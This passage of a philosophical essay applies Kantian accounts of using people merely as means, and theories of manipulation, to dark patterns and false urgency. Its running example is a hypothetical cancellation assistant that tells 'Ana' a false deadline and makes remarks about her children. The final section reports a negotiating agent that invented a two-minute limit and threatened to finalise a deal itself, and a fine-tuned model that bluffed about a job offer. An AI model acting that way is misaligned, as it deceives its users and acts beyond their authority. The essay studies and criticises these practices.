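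Korsgaard is sceptical about agreeing in advance to be deceived. A patient can tell her doctor not to reveal a fatal illness even if she asks, but if she does ask, she can't be certain that the answer is true. Korsgaard deals with hard cases in another way, by treating the ban on lying as part of an ideal of human relations and allowing special principles for dealing with evil. On this view, you may lie to a murderer who comes to your door looking for your friend, partly because he is trying to deceive you. These principles may also cover the lie about Grey, although the person deceived in that case is innocent. They don't help with the case of the sister-in-law, because the birthday party involves no evil.

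Kerstein's own proposal combines the tests of consent and end sharing. Roughly, an agent treats someone merely as a means if it is reasonable for the agent to believe that the person can neither consent to the use nor share its end. The sister-in-law can't consent to your lie, but she could share the end of keeping the party secret. The jogger can't consent to CPR but presumably wants to live. Your tennis opponent can't share your end but could have refused to play. None of these three cases meets the condition, but the false promise does. Because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, it doesn't settle whether someone who lies to you for an end you would have shared has used you merely as a means.

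### Kleingeld's three conditions

Kleingeld thinks that other readers have put too much weight on "cannot". Kant begins by saying that the lender does not share the borrower's end, and mentions the impossibility only to explain why. She also cites notes from a lecture course that Kant gave while he was writing the *Groundwork*, in which he says of a servant under contract that "He must also will it". In a later work, Kant requires the actual consent of servants, who can also revoke it. On Kleingeld's account, you use another person merely as a means if and only if:

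1. you use that person as a means to realise your own ends;
2. you do not, as a matter of moral principle, make this use conditional on their consent;
3. the consent in question is their genuine, actual consent to serving your end as a means in that particular way.

The third clause specifies the consent that the second requires. To give genuine consent, people must be competent and know what end they will serve and what it will require of them. Deceit, misunderstanding and manipulation all rule out genuine consent, so we need to know what manipulation is before we can apply the test to a manipulative design.

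The second clause makes Kleingeld's account unusual. She imagines a dictator who is annihilating an ethnic group and subjects some of its members to dangerous medical experiments. One of them, a radical utilitarian, genuinely consents because he believes the results will benefit humanity. The dictator laughs when she hears this, because she never cared whether anyone consented. If the victim's consent were all that mattered, the dictator would be using everyone except the utilitarian merely as a means, although she treats them all the same way. On Kleingeld's account, she uses him merely as a means too, because she would have gone ahead without his consent.

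The philosopher Claudia Blöser objected with the example of a dictator who takes only volunteers because the dictator is confident that enough utilitarians will come forward. Kleingeld (2024), in *Agents, Actions, and Mere Means*, replied that this dictator seems to prefer volunteers because they are less trouble. The dictator doesn't regard their consent as morally necessary, so she still uses them merely as means.

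The reply is consistent but has a surprising consequence. Suppose two companies have identical, honest cancellation pages, one because its managers believe customers must be free to leave and the other because a regulator requires it. On this view, only the second company would be using its customers merely as means.

Kleingeld can accept this because she separates what people do from the principle on which they do it, which Kant calls a maxim. Kant's example is a shopkeeper who charges children the normal price only because it is good for business. He does the right thing on a bad maxim. Kleingeld adds a man who roams parks looking for joggers to resuscitate because he wants to be famous. He uses the jogger merely as a means to his own glory, but saving her life would still be permissible. By the same reasoning, the regulated company's page is fine, whatever its managers' motives.

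The ordinary rescuer was a harder case for Kleingeld. She first argued that he doesn't use the jogger, because his means is the CPR. This isn't very convincing, since he does use her on Kerstein's definition, and Irina Schumski objected that Kleingeld should address the jogger's lack of consent. In 2024, Kleingeld added that rescuers may presume that people who suddenly collapse want to go on living, unless there is evidence otherwise, such as a living will. The presumption covers the CPR but not the publicity, so the man who wants to be famous may not post pictures of himself with his hands on her chest.

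This is a better answer, but it weakens the requirement of actual consent, because the jogger has not consented. It also leaves unclear why you shouldn't presume your sister-in-law's consent to a harmless lie. Kleingeld could say that you can ask your sister-in-law but not the jogger. Parfit would answer that you can't ask her without spoiling the surprise.

People sometimes agree to something only because they have no real alternative, as when they pay a price gouger for water. Kleingeld argues that their consent is not genuine, though she recognises that this is open to debate. If she is right, consent can fail to be genuine even when nobody has lied.

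Trivial cases may be the most difficult. If you move your chair so that a stranger's head keeps the sun out of your eyes, you use the stranger without consent. The encyclopedia raises this objection against all accounts based on actual consent. Kleingeld can't easily deny that you are using the stranger, because he figures in your reasoning as a sunshade. The hikers likewise use the man's knowledge of the way down without asking him. It seems wrong to require consent for this sort of thing.

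### Duties owed to the person

Melissa Seymour Fahmy thinks that consent matters only where it can lift a duty. On her account, we use someone merely as a means if and only if, in using them, we violate a duty we owe them. Consent can lift many duties. For example, you may take your neighbour's car if she lends it to you. But Fahmy argues that killing people for your own purposes can wrong them even if they agree. What the dictator does to the utilitarian would therefore wrong him, regardless of his consent and of her reasons for ignoring it.

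This gives sensible results in the other cases too. You don't owe a stranger a duty not to sit in his shade, and the hikers probably don't owe the man a duty to announce themselves. The passer-by owes the jogger help and gives it. The surprise party is less clear because it depends on whether we owe people a duty not to tell them harmless lies.

That last case also shows a drawback of Fahmy's account. Kant seems to use his rule to explain why false promises are wrong, but on Fahmy's account we must already know that we have a duty not to make them. The encyclopedia raises a related worry, that such accounts are only as clear as the moral notions they depend on. Fahmy accepts that we need to know some of our duties first, and looks for them in the other half of Kant's formula, which requires us to treat people as ends. For dark patterns, we would have to decide whether a company owes its customers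 an easy way to leave before we could say that it uses them merely as means by making it hard.

Kleingeld has answered some of Fahmy's criticisms, including one about a thief who takes a bag from an unlocked car without thinking about the owner. If using people depends on the agent's reasoning, the thief doesn't seem to be using anyone, although Kant counts attacks on property among his examples of it. Kleingeld replies that people's property belongs to them in such a way that taking it means using them, just as taking someone's kidney would.

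Another objection is that people sometimes consent to being used merely as means. *Consent and the Mere Means Principle* points out that Kant thought people could use even themselves merely as means, and that servile people may agree to let others do it. Kleingeld answers that we must not ask for consent to degrading uses, and can't escape responsibility by saying the other person agreed. This seems right, but it brings her closer to Fahmy, because it relies on duties that consent doesn't remove.

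### Attitudes

Parfit takes the word "merely" more literally. He imagines two scientists who experiment on animals. The first uses whatever method gives the best data, however much pain it causes. The second uses only painless methods, though she knows they are less effective. Both use the animals as means, but only the first treats them merely as means. This would be true even on a day when the first scientist's best method happened to be painless, because it depends on what she would have done if a painful method had worked better.

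For Parfit, we don't treat people merely as means if some moral belief governs our treatment of them in a relevant and significant way. Choosing to bear a burden for their sake can also be enough. His example is the bandits who held up his mother's boat on a Chinese river in the 1930s. Their principles allowed them to take only half of anyone's property, and they let her choose whether to give up her engagement ring or her wedding ring, so they did not treat her merely as a means, even though they may have acted wrongly.

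Robert Audi gives a similar definition. He says that treating people merely as means is doing something to them from purely instrumental motives, with no concern for any other aspect of the action and a disposition not to develop any.

These accounts also seem to condemn people who do nothing wrong. Parfit describes a gangster who regards a coffee seller as he would a vending machine, and would steal from the seller if it were worth the trouble. The gangster treats the seller merely as a means, but he does nothing wrong when he pays for his coffee. Parfit even allows that the gangster may bruise the leg of a stranger he sees as a mere tool, if that is the only way to save his child's life. Parfit concludes that Kant's rule should apply only to attitudes. It is wrong to regard people as mere tools, but when a harmful act is wrong, it is because the harm is unnecessary or too great for the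 good the act does.

Kleingeld would presumably compare the gangster to the shopkeeper. The gangster uses the coffee seller merely as a means, because he doesn't make it a matter of principle to get the seller's agreement, but his purchase is permissible. She also blames translators for some of the confusion. Kant wrote about "using" people, but several influential English translations have "treating", which can include regarding someone as a thing without using them.

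A more serious problem for attitude accounts is that they seem to imply that Kant's borrower doesn't use the lender merely as a means. The encyclopedia points out that he might have some scruples, such as refusing to make the false promise if it would bankrupt the lender. Then he doesn't regard the lender as a mere tool, but he is Kant's own example of someone who uses another person merely as a means. The same would go for a company that lies to customers about discounts but would never sell them unsafe food. Parfit's word "significant" is meant to exclude token scruples, but it is hard to say how significant a scruple has to be.

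Parfit combines his account with an idea about rational consent. If we treat people only in ways they could rationally consent to, knowing all the relevant facts, we don't treat them merely as means. But he thinks people could often rationally consent to large sacrifices. He imagines a runaway train that we can stop, saving five people, only by dropping a woman onto the track. She could rationally choose to die for the five, so these principles permit us to drop her even if she would refuse. Parfit adds that the act may still be wrong for some other reason. Kleingeld thinks this gets Kant badly wrong. She objects that similar views would allow people to steal from rich misers to help the poor, on the grounds that the misers ought to agree.

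### Agents and patients

Some of these accounts focus on the person who uses someone, and others on the person used, whom philosophers call the patient. The two kinds usually agree, but Kerstein describes a case in which they do not. An ageing salesman wants his company's latest sales leads and threatens to reveal his office manager's secret unless she gets them for him. She thinks he is joking, her colleagues already know the secret, and company policy entitles him to the leads, so she gets them.

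On a patient-focused account, he has not used her merely as a means, because she agreed freely and knew what he wanted. On an agent-focused account, the answer depends instead on what he had reason to believe, which is that he had frightened her into helping. Some philosophers say he acted wrongly, while others say he only revealed a nasty attitude.

In a contrasting case, Kerstein describes a passenger who hails a taxi, not knowing that someone has hypnotised the driver so that he can't refuse any request. It would be unfair to blame the passenger, and Kerstein uses the case against O'Neill's account. *Consent and the Mere Means Principle* replies that the objection works only against a patient-focused version, and that both O'Neill and Korsgaard ask whether the agent's way of acting leaves room for consent.

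An agent-focused account can excuse some honest mistakes about consent without excusing all of them. Kleingeld describes a medical researcher who carefully obtains her subjects' consent but doesn't realise that one form came from the subject's identical twin. She has been deceived, and has not used the subject merely as a means. By contrast, Kleingeld condemns a man who wrongly believes that a woman has consented to sex. He is responsible for his mistake because he should have realised from her visible discomfort that she hadn't consented.

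The same distinction applies to dark patterns that don't work. If a customer recognises a false deadline and accepts the discount only because it is a good price, there is little to object to on a patient-focused account. The company still tried to deceive her, which is what would matter on an agent-focused account.

### Absolute or pro tanto

Kant's prohibition has no exceptions. Kerstein thinks using people merely as means is only pro tanto wrong, meaning there is always a moral reason against it but stronger reasons can outweigh it. Many people would say that we should use one person, without giving them any chance to refuse, if that were the only way to save a million from a nuclear attack.

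We could avoid some of these conflicts by adding exceptions to the definition. Suppose two muggers attack a man, and he escapes by shoving one into the other. He uses the mugger, who has no chance to refuse, but few people would blame him. The encyclopedia suggests an exception for people who are defending themselves or others against someone who would use them merely as means. But the definition soon becomes unwieldy, and this exception wouldn't resolve the case of the million people.

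A review of Kerstein's book *How to Treat Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects to the pro tanto version because Kant's principle is supposed to be a fundamental principle of practical reason, and fundamental principles of this kind have no exceptions. The reviewer thinks that by weighing the principle against other reasons, Kerstein loses the chance to explain all of morality in a unified way, which is the main attraction of Kantian ethics. This may be true, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks we should save the million.

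Kleingeld keeps the absolute prohibition. She argues that it strictly forbids any action that people can do only by using others merely as means, including deceiving and stealing. Actions that people can also do on a better principle, such as charging a fair price, remain permissible even when done for bad reasons.

For most dark patterns, it makes little difference whether the rule is absolute or pro tanto, because wanting another month's fee is not a weighty reason for a company to wrong someone. The difference would matter if a pharmacy's assistant invented a deadline to get a patient to renew an urgently needed prescription. If the lie uses the patient merely as a means, the absolute version requires the assistant to find another way to persuade them. On the pro tanto version, the danger to the patient's health might justify the lie.

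### What to ask about Ana's assistant

Ana has said that she wants to cancel, and the assistant has replied with a false deadline, a remark about her children, another offer to pause or a telephone number. Each account directs us to a different question about that reply:

- **Korsgaard:** Did the reply prevent Ana from choosing whether to contribute to the company's end, or depend for its effect on her ignorance or powerlessness?
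- **End sharing as practical rationality:** Could Ana rationally pursue her own ends alongside the company's end of collecting another month's fee? If not, would she give hers up, knowing what would follow?
- **O'Neill:** Could Ana have put a stop to this use of her by refusing?
- **Kerstein:** Was it reasonable to believe that she could neither consent to the use nor share its end?
- **Kleingeld:** Did the assistant, or the company behind it, make keeping her as a customer conditional on her genuine consent, as a matter of moral principle?
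- **Fahmy:** Did the reply violate a duty that the company owed to Ana?
- **Parfit:** Did any significant moral belief limit what the company was prepared to do to keep her?
- **Audi:** Did whoever was responsible for the reply care about anything except whether it would work?

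## Manipulation and the exploitation of cognitive bias

On Kleingeld's account, manipulation rules out genuine consent, so we need a way to tell which designs are manipulative without first deciding whether they use people merely as means. Defining manipulative designs as those that treat people as things to operate would be circular, because treating people that way is using them merely as means. We would have to know whether the company manipulated Ana to find out whether it used her merely as a means, and vice versa.

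The EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, but Ruohonen and colleagues point out that none of the EU laws on dark patterns defines manipulation.

The circularity doesn't affect every case. If the assistant lies to Ana about a deadline, we don't need a theory of manipulation to see that she hasn't agreed to what is happening, because she doesn't know about it. The problem arises with influences that neither deceive nor force anyone, such as a well-placed default, a well-chosen phrase or a sulk. For these, we need to explain manipulation without referring to means and ends.

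### Influence without lies or threats

Deceiving people means intentionally causing them to believe something false. Coercing them means, roughly, making the consequences of refusal so bad that no reasonable person would refuse. Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from coercion and from rational persuasion, and many count deception as a form of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in March 2026, opens with ten tactics that Irving might try on Tonya after failing to persuade her with reasons. He might exaggerate the advantages of what he wants, make her feel guilty for preferring something else, make her doubt her own judgement, threaten to sulk, or nag. People could reasonably call any of these tactics manipulation, but it is hard to say what they have in common.

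Joseph Raz suggested that coercion interferes with people's options, while manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". This distinction is helpful, but some manipulators work on people's options too. Joel Rudinow described a malingerer who tries to get a bed in a psychiatric ward by fooling a police officer into thinking he is suicidal. The psychiatrist isn't fooled, but her hospital's rules force her to admit him at the officer's request. She has no false beliefs and reasons well, yet it still seems natural to say that he manipulated her. Claudia Mills would disagree, because she reserves the word for attempts to change what goes on in someone's head. On her usage, making it harder to cancel a subscription isn't manipulation, though it may be wrong for other reasons.

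### Theories of manipulation

Most manipulators need their victims to think, contrary to the simplest theory, which says that manipulation bypasses people's reason altogether. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, cites a story by Alfred Mele that does fit the theory. A dean who wants an academic called Beth to work harder hires psychologists to brainwash her, and her reasoning plays no part in the change. Few manipulators can do anything like this. In one of Gorin's own cases, a presidential candidate who is very sceptical about God quotes Scripture to win over religious conservatives, who infer that he is like them and vote for him. His plan depends on that inference, so he can't be bypassing their reason.

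Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The definition fits framing effects well. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if their doctors say that 90% survive it than if they say that 10% die, and patients presumably don't notice that the wording has influenced them. The definition doesn't fit a teenager who nags for a new phone, since the parents know what is going on. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner 2024) notes that Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum would class open influence as either persuasion, perhaps with bad reasons, or coercion. Neither label suits the teenager very well, because asking for the tenth time isn't an argument for buying the phone and is too mild to count as coercion.

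Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares a manipulator to someone adjusting another person's levers. The levers control beliefs, desires and emotions, and each has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and we should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what we think we have most reason to do, and emotions should suit the situation. A manipulator tries to move these levers away from their ideal settings. This explains how someone can manipulate with the truth. In one of Noggle's examples, Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, and Jack reminds Jill that her employer may be about to lay people off. She already knows this, and it's true, but he wants her to be anxious so that he can bully her into visiting his family.

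For Noggle, the ideal settings are the ones the influencer believes in, just as lying depends on what the liar believes. The disadvantage is that sincere people can never manipulate. Werner imagines a racist school principal who speaks condescendingly to a student to make her afraid, because he thinks someone from her group ought to feel afraid. On Noggle's account he isn't manipulating her, since he is moving her towards what he considers her ideal state. Similarly, if the managers of a meal-kit company sincerely believed that parents who stop cooking should feel guilty, they could make Ana feel guilty without manipulating her on this account.

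Other philosophers have described manipulation as pressure too weak to be coercive. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give the example of a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient doesn't take a drug. The patient isn't convinced that he needs it, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. The doctor doesn't seem to be tricking him, because he really would be upset. But Iago, a standard example of a manipulator, puts hardly any pressure on Othello when he tricks him into suspecting his wife. Most writers on pressure therefore claim only that it is one kind of manipulation.

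Defining manipulation as trickery or pressure doesn't explain why one word covers both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle argues in his 2025 book that both work by inducing a mistake. People who fall for a trick acquire a faulty belief or emotion, and people who yield to pressure act akratically, doing what they themselves judge to be worse. This would cover a patient who thinks he should refuse a drug but takes it because he can't face his doctor's displeasure. But another patient under the same pressure might correctly judge that a good relationship with his doctor is worth the trouble of taking the drug. He makes no mistake, so the account wouldn't cover him, even though the doctor treated both patients the same way.

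Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* argues that manipulators don't care whether their methods help people see reasons for doing what the manipulators want. To influence people without manipulating them, you must use a method that does help them see such reasons, and you must be disposed to choose a different method if it didn't. Mark, a terrible cook, fails both conditions when he tells his wife that he will hurt himself unless she eats his lunch. A politician who gives good arguments for protecting the environment, but only because they win votes, fails the second. The account also counts sulking as manipulation when people have no conscious plan but are absorbed in getting their way.

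Klenk's account may be too broad. A job candidate who wears a suit because suits impress interviewers isn't trying to show them reasons to hire her, but few of us would call her manipulative. Klenk could reply that this is harmless manipulation, since on this account manipulation isn't always wrong. But then we could know that a design was manipulative and still not know whether it undermined anyone's consent.

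Some philosophers have given up on defining manipulation. Shlomo Cohen argued in 2025 that cases of manipulation only resemble one another, and that we see an influence as manipulation when the metaphor of operating a mechanism fits it. The features that make it fit include exploiting psychological vulnerabilities, being hard to see through and having effects the person doesn't want, but none of these is necessary. On the bias-only view, by contrast, a dark pattern uses someone merely as a means only if it exploits a certain kind of vulnerability.

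### The argument for the bias-only view

We can state the view as an argument:

1. An influence uses a person merely as a means only if it gets round that person's reason.
2. An influence gets round a person's reason only by exploiting a cognitive bias.
3. So a dark pattern that exploits no cognitive bias does not use anyone merely as a means.

The first premise has support in the Kantian tradition. A company that gives Ana reasons and leaves the decision to her seems to respect the rational capacity that Kant's formula protects. Thomas Hill drew from Kant's discussion of respect the idea that we should reason with people instead of manipulating them by nonrational techniques. Werner (2022), in *Manipulation and the Value of Rational Agency*, also thinks that a revised Kantian account of manipulation is promising, although Noggle and others have challenged the idea that manipulation subverts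 rational agency.

The best case for the second premise is practical. Companies that want to steer thousands of customers need to predict which way those customers will go. Random errors in reasoning don't help, because they would lead some customers to stay and others to leave. A bias pushes most people in the same direction, so designers can rely on it. Hypnosis and subliminal messages would also bypass reason if they worked as well as people imagine, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their reputation as almost certainly wildly exaggerated. Biases therefore seem to be the only practical means left.

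### Testing the premises

Gorin describes a case that casts doubt on the first premise. Candidate Green is running for president only because she wants to cut greenhouse gas emissions, but she knows she would lose if she campaigned mainly on that. She learns from polling experts which policies voters want, argues for them persuasively and wins. Then she aggressively implements climate policies that most of her supporters oppose. Gorin adds that the popular policies were also the right ones, so her voters had good reasons for choosing her. He thinks she manipulated them anyway. She also seems to have used them merely as means, because they never agreed to serve her actual end.

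A defender could reply that Green did bypass the voters' reason, by keeping quiet about a plan that would have changed their votes. This is plausible, and I doubt her case refutes the first premise by itself. But the reply counts against the second premise, because not knowing a candidate's plans isn't a cognitive bias.

Open guilt-tripping is a less clear case. In an example from Noggle, Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat. On Gretel's turn she wants Lebanese food, and Hansel sulks because he wants Chinese. She already knew his preference, and he is playing on her sympathy to make it count for more than it should. Sympathy isn't a bias, and someone who had none would be worse at thinking about her friends. We might call it a bias that Gretel gives too much weight to Hansel's visible unhappiness. But if every excessive response to other people's feelings is a cognitive bias,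 the bias-only view loses much of its interest, since it was supposed to pick out a special class of dark patterns.

Gretel might also be unmoved by the sulk and just want a pleasant evening. Then she may be right to give in, and Hansel gets his way without bypassing her reason. A defender of the first premise can reasonably say that he hasn't used her merely as a means, because she knows what he is doing and can refuse, though dinner would then be awkward.

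Lies are a more serious problem because they can work on people who have no biases. Suppose that Ana is a perfect reasoner, and that a company with an honest record gets her to stay by falsely telling her that a discount ends tonight. If the lie bypasses her reason, the second premise is false, because she has no biases to exploit. If it doesn't, on the grounds that her reasoning was flawless, the first premise is false, because lying to people for their money is Kant's own example of using them merely as means.

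It isn't a mistake to believe a source that is usually honest, and anyone who refused to would know very little about the world. So although people are sometimes too trusting, the defender can't answer the objection just by calling trust a bias.

Massimo Renzo's account of manipulation explains why good reasoning is so little protection. He argues that manipulators exploit people's ability to respond to reasons for their own ends, turning it against them rather than switching it off. On this view, a perfect reasoner may even be easier to steer with a lie than someone whose thoughts wander. Klenk goes further and suggests that you could manipulate even Mr Spock, the logical character from *Star Trek*, using only written proofs. This is harder to accept, at least if the proofs are sound and you have nothing to hide.

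### When a program does the shopping

Dark patterns can now cost people money without influencing anyone's thinking. In *SusBench*, researchers inserted nine types of dark pattern into 55 real websites and gave shopping tasks to 29 people and five software agents, which ran models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The people avoided the dark patterns 67.5% of the time, and the best agent avoided them 68.3% of the time.

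People and agents also struggled with the same types of dark pattern, including preselected options. One page had a $99.99-a-year subscription already selected, and the shopper had to pick "No, thanks" to avoid it. People avoided preselected options in 44% of cases and the agents in 13% to 37%, though newer agents may well do better. The differences between people and individual agents were not statistically significant.

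Some of the agents' mistakes had causes that don't affect humans. Three of the agents used the page's code and screenshots in which software had drawn boxes around the buttons. Some boxes left out the small "Advertisement" label above a button, which probably led the agent to mistake the advertisement for a real checkout button. Two of these three agents avoided disguised advertisements less than half the time, while the two agents that saw only plain screenshots avoided 84% of them.

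Suppose Ana sends an agent like this to order a blender, and it leaves a preselected subscription in place. She loses $99.99, but the shop hasn't exploited any bias of hers, because she never saw the page. On the bias-only view, the shop therefore hasn't used her merely as a means. If she had shopped herself and kept the subscription through inertia, then on that view the shop would have used her merely as a means. It would be odd if the shop could avoid this charge just because she delegated the task.

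Perhaps the bias doesn't have to be the victim's own. If a salesman exploits an assistant's biases to get the assistant to overspend his employer's money, the employer has a complaint too. But the assistant is a person whom the salesman can use merely as a means, and presumably the program isn't. The program's tendency to leave options unchanged matters only because it lets the shop take Ana's money without her agreement. A simpler explanation of her complaint is that she asked for a blender and never agreed to a subscription. Kleingeld's point about theft also applies here, since taking people's property can be a way of using them.

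### Is exploiting a bias enough?

Even if it's possible to use people merely as means without exploiting a bias, exploiting a bias might still always involve using them this way. Nudges test this claim. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler use "nudge" to mean a subtle, non-coercive influence that someone deliberately introduces to get people to make better choices. For example, a cafeteria manager might put healthier food at eye level because people tend to take what they see first.

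Some defenders of nudges say that a cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level, so choosing fruit can't be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies with the case of Jones, who is going to a job interview in a crowded subway car. He can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes. The manager probably has a better defence, which is that putting fruit at eye level is good for the customers and anyone who wants cake can still reach it.

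Gorin describes two doctors who exploit the same bias. Dr Rasmussin has already decided not to give his ninety-year-old patient, Ms Jackson, the expensive treatment she demands, but he doesn't want to hurt her by saying so. He tells her that 10% of patients don't survive the treatment, rather than that 90% do, and she decides to "refuse" it. The other doctor has a severely depressed patient who can't bring herself to make a decision that fits her own considered judgement, so the doctor frames the facts in a way that helps her make it.

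Gorin thinks that both doctors manipulate their patients, but that the second does nothing even pro tanto wrong, because the patient isn't responding well to reasons and the doctor steers her towards a choice she has good reason to make. Gorin leaves open whether Rasmussin acts wrongly. But Ms Jackson might complain that Rasmussin lets her believe the decision is hers when he has already made it, which would be objectionable even if he had used no framing effect.

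Companies could use defaults in a similarly helpful way. A meal-kit service, for example, could skip the next box unless the customer chooses meals for it, tell all its customers about this default and let them change it with one click. The default relies on the same inertia as an automatically renewing subscription, but it saves forgetful customers money. I can't see how this uses them merely as means. Renzo would be stricter about some helpful manipulation. He argues that manipulating people to make sure they achieve their own goals still imposes an end on them, because it doesn't leave them free to decide whether and how to pursue those goals. This may be a fair criticism of the doctor with the depressed patient, but it has little force against a default that the company announces and customers can easily change.

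The view of Ruohonen and colleagues that dark patterns are not always wrong gives little support to this conclusion. They reached that view by assessing imaginary software projects in terms of duty, consequences and the character of the people involved. But they use "dark pattern" broadly enough to include deceptive software in cyber security. In one of their background examples, an organisation has outsiders trick its own staff to make them more alert to attacks. This may well be acceptable, but it hardly counts as a dark pattern if dark patterns steer people against their own intentions or interests. Their test of duty also treats whatever is legal as ethical, which they acknowledge is debatable. Kant would not have accepted this, so we can learn little about his rule from their results.

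Perhaps exploiting a bias is wrong when the company does it secretly, and a warning would make it acceptable. An experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues gives some evidence about how people respond to warnings. During a trip-planning task, a chatbot recommended one Paris hotel enthusiastically and described another in a single flat sentence. The first hotel was more expensive and had worse ratings, which participants could check on Google. Half the people who received no warnings chose it. In another group, an animated dog barked when it detected a dark pattern and named the type it suspected, and only 13% chose the worse hotel. Each group had just thirty people, but the difference is large.

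Across all the decisions, though, people who had read about dark patterns beforehand still followed the chatbot's steering about 60% of the time, and those who had to write a reply to each warning before continuing followed it 63% of the time. Bias doesn't necessarily explain all of these choices, because most of them were about whether to accept a suggestion from the chatbot. If the chatbot pays you an empty compliment and then suggests a good museum, you can see through the compliment and still go to the museum. The hotel choice is better evidence that bias overrode people's judgment, because one hotel was plainly the worse deal, although nobody had to pay for a room.

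The barking dog changed people's choices without measurably raising their awareness of dark patterns, so it may itself be a nudge that works partly without their awareness. Poonsiriwong and colleagues admit that a monitor like this adds a second layer of persuasion, and that someone with worse motives could use it to steer people. But the dog left people to make their own choices, and most would presumably be glad of the help if someone explained how it worked.

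### Consent without a theory of manipulation

We may be able to avoid the circle without settling what manipulation is. Anne Barnhill has argued that for many purposes in applied ethics, we can identify the feature of an influence that people complain about and ask whether influence with that feature is a problem. For consent, the relevant features are the two Korsgaard picked out, knowledge and power, and we can usually tell whether a person had both without calling anything manipulative.

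Biases are harder because Ana might know all the facts and be free to refuse, yet still choose differently if the company had arranged the page another way. We could ask whether she would withdraw her agreement if she learned how the company had obtained it, and whether the company was counting on her not finding out. She probably wouldn't mind learning that the service skips boxes by default because customers are forgetful, but she would want her money back if she learned that a shop had preselected a subscription in the hope that she wouldn't notice. These questions only help us decide whether the consent she gave was genuine, without replacing it with imaginary consent, as Parfit's appeal to rational consent might.

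We can't always know what someone would say on learning the truth, and people sometimes resent harmless things. This method also doesn't help with open pressure, because a customer who is nagged or shamed may already know the truth. In those cases, we have to ask what she had to put up with to refuse, and whether the company had any right to impose it on her.

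## False urgency

The assistant falsely tells Ana that the half-price rate lasts ten minutes. But sellers can also hurry people without saying anything false, and we need to distinguish those practices from false urgency before we can judge any of them.

### True, false and misleading deadlines

Urgency is false only when the claimed deadline or scarcity doesn't exist. Suppose the meal-kit kitchen orders its ingredients at noon on Thursday, so Ana can't change that week's box afterwards. That deadline is real, and she could fairly complain if nobody told her about it. It would still be real if the company announced it in a way that caused panic, with capital letters and a new message every minute.

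Sellers can also create a deadline just to hurry people. A half-price offer might end at midnight only because the marketing department thinks customers will then decide faster. We may dislike the tactic, but it isn't false urgency if the company really does refuse the discount to someone who asks at five past twelve, because the customers who believed in the deadline were right.

Some claims are true but misleading. Mathur and colleagues found a "flash sale" with a countdown timer at Mattress Firm, where most of the discounted products stayed the same from one day to the next. *The Patterns of Digital Deception* (2024) cites a consumer group's finding that travel websites report low availability for obscure room types. "Only one left" may be true of the room type while the hotel is half empty. Sellers can also hint at scarcity without making a definite claim. *But what is your honest answer?*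 (2025) includes an instruction telling a model to do this, for example by saying that programming courses "tend to fill quickly". It makes sense to count these as false urgency if they lead people to believe in a shortage that doesn't exist.

### How it works

A false deadline can work entirely by changing what people believe. Buyers who think an offer ends tonight may expect to lose it if they look at competitors first, when in fact it will still be there tomorrow. According to *The Patterns of Digital Deception*, sellers who present a permanent price as a limited-time sale hope to catch customers who would otherwise have researched other products.

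The scarcity bias can also distort people's judgement, and hurried shoppers take shortcuts. According to a paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they often fall back on familiar brands, which favours whoever advertises most. The paper adds that a time limit doesn't necessarily put anyone under pressure.

Conversely, people can feel hurried when there is no time limit. In *Deception at Scale*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) had four language models write components for online shops and explain the designs. The models often chose red or red-orange buttons, and some of the explanations mentioned creating urgency or excitement. A red button contains no claim about time that could be false, but it may still make someone rush.

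### Timers and stock counts on shopping sites

In the 2019 crawl of shopping sites, Mathur and colleagues joined their screenshots of each timer into a video. They called a timer deceptive if it restarted with the same offer, or if the offer stayed open after it ran out. By this test, 40% of the timers were deceptive. The true share may have been higher, because the test could not detect deception in timers with more than five days left.

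Messages about low stock were more common than timers, but the researchers could show deception in only 17 of the 632. Sixteen of the sites using those 17 messages lowered the number on a fixed schedule, and the other generated a random number whenever the page loaded. The count is probably low, because the researchers excluded any site whose numbers didn't change between visits, such as a shop that always shows "only 3 left". Sites also showed 88 messages about a sale ending soon that gave no date, and such claims are hard to prove false.

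Counting how often countdown timers appear doesn't show how they affect shoppers. In *Modeling Behavioral Signals in Job Scams* (2026), payments to scammers were concentrated in encounters that involved time pressure. But the sample was small, and scammers may press hardest when someone is already about to pay. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) used a more controlled task, in which participants shopped for paperclips and could avoid the dark pattern only by choosing a product without a countdown timer. But participants who chose the product with the timer may have believed the deadline, felt rushed by it, or preferred that product for other reasons. To better separate false belief from pressure, researchers could tell half the participants that the timer is fake. If those participants still hurried, false belief couldn't be the reason.

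### Agents that invent deadlines

Kran and colleagues left fake urgency and fake scarcity out of DarkBench in 2025 because they thought language models rarely made time-limited offers. This was reasonable for chatbots with nothing to sell, but agents now negotiate and sell.

*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) describes an agent negotiating on a user's behalf over firewood, food and water. The other side had agreed to a split worth 21 points to the user, who could have accepted it or held out for more firewood. The agent invented a two-minute limit and threatened to finalise the deal itself unless the user objected in time. The paper calls this "unsupported urgency". The deal was good, well above the user's walk-away threshold of five points, but nothing in the negotiation required an answer in two minutes, and the deadline would have become real only if the agent had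 carried out its threat.

An agent can also claim that something is scarce without knowing whether it is. Ana's assistant might say that other customers are about to take the last delivery slot, although it can't see the bookings. Even if this were true, she would wrongly assume that the assistant had checked. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), a small model fine-tuned on partly misaligned data played a job applicant and claimed to have a slightly higher offer from another employer, although it had none according to the prompt. The prompt also described this bluff as a common tactic, so the example shows little about what a model would do unprompted.

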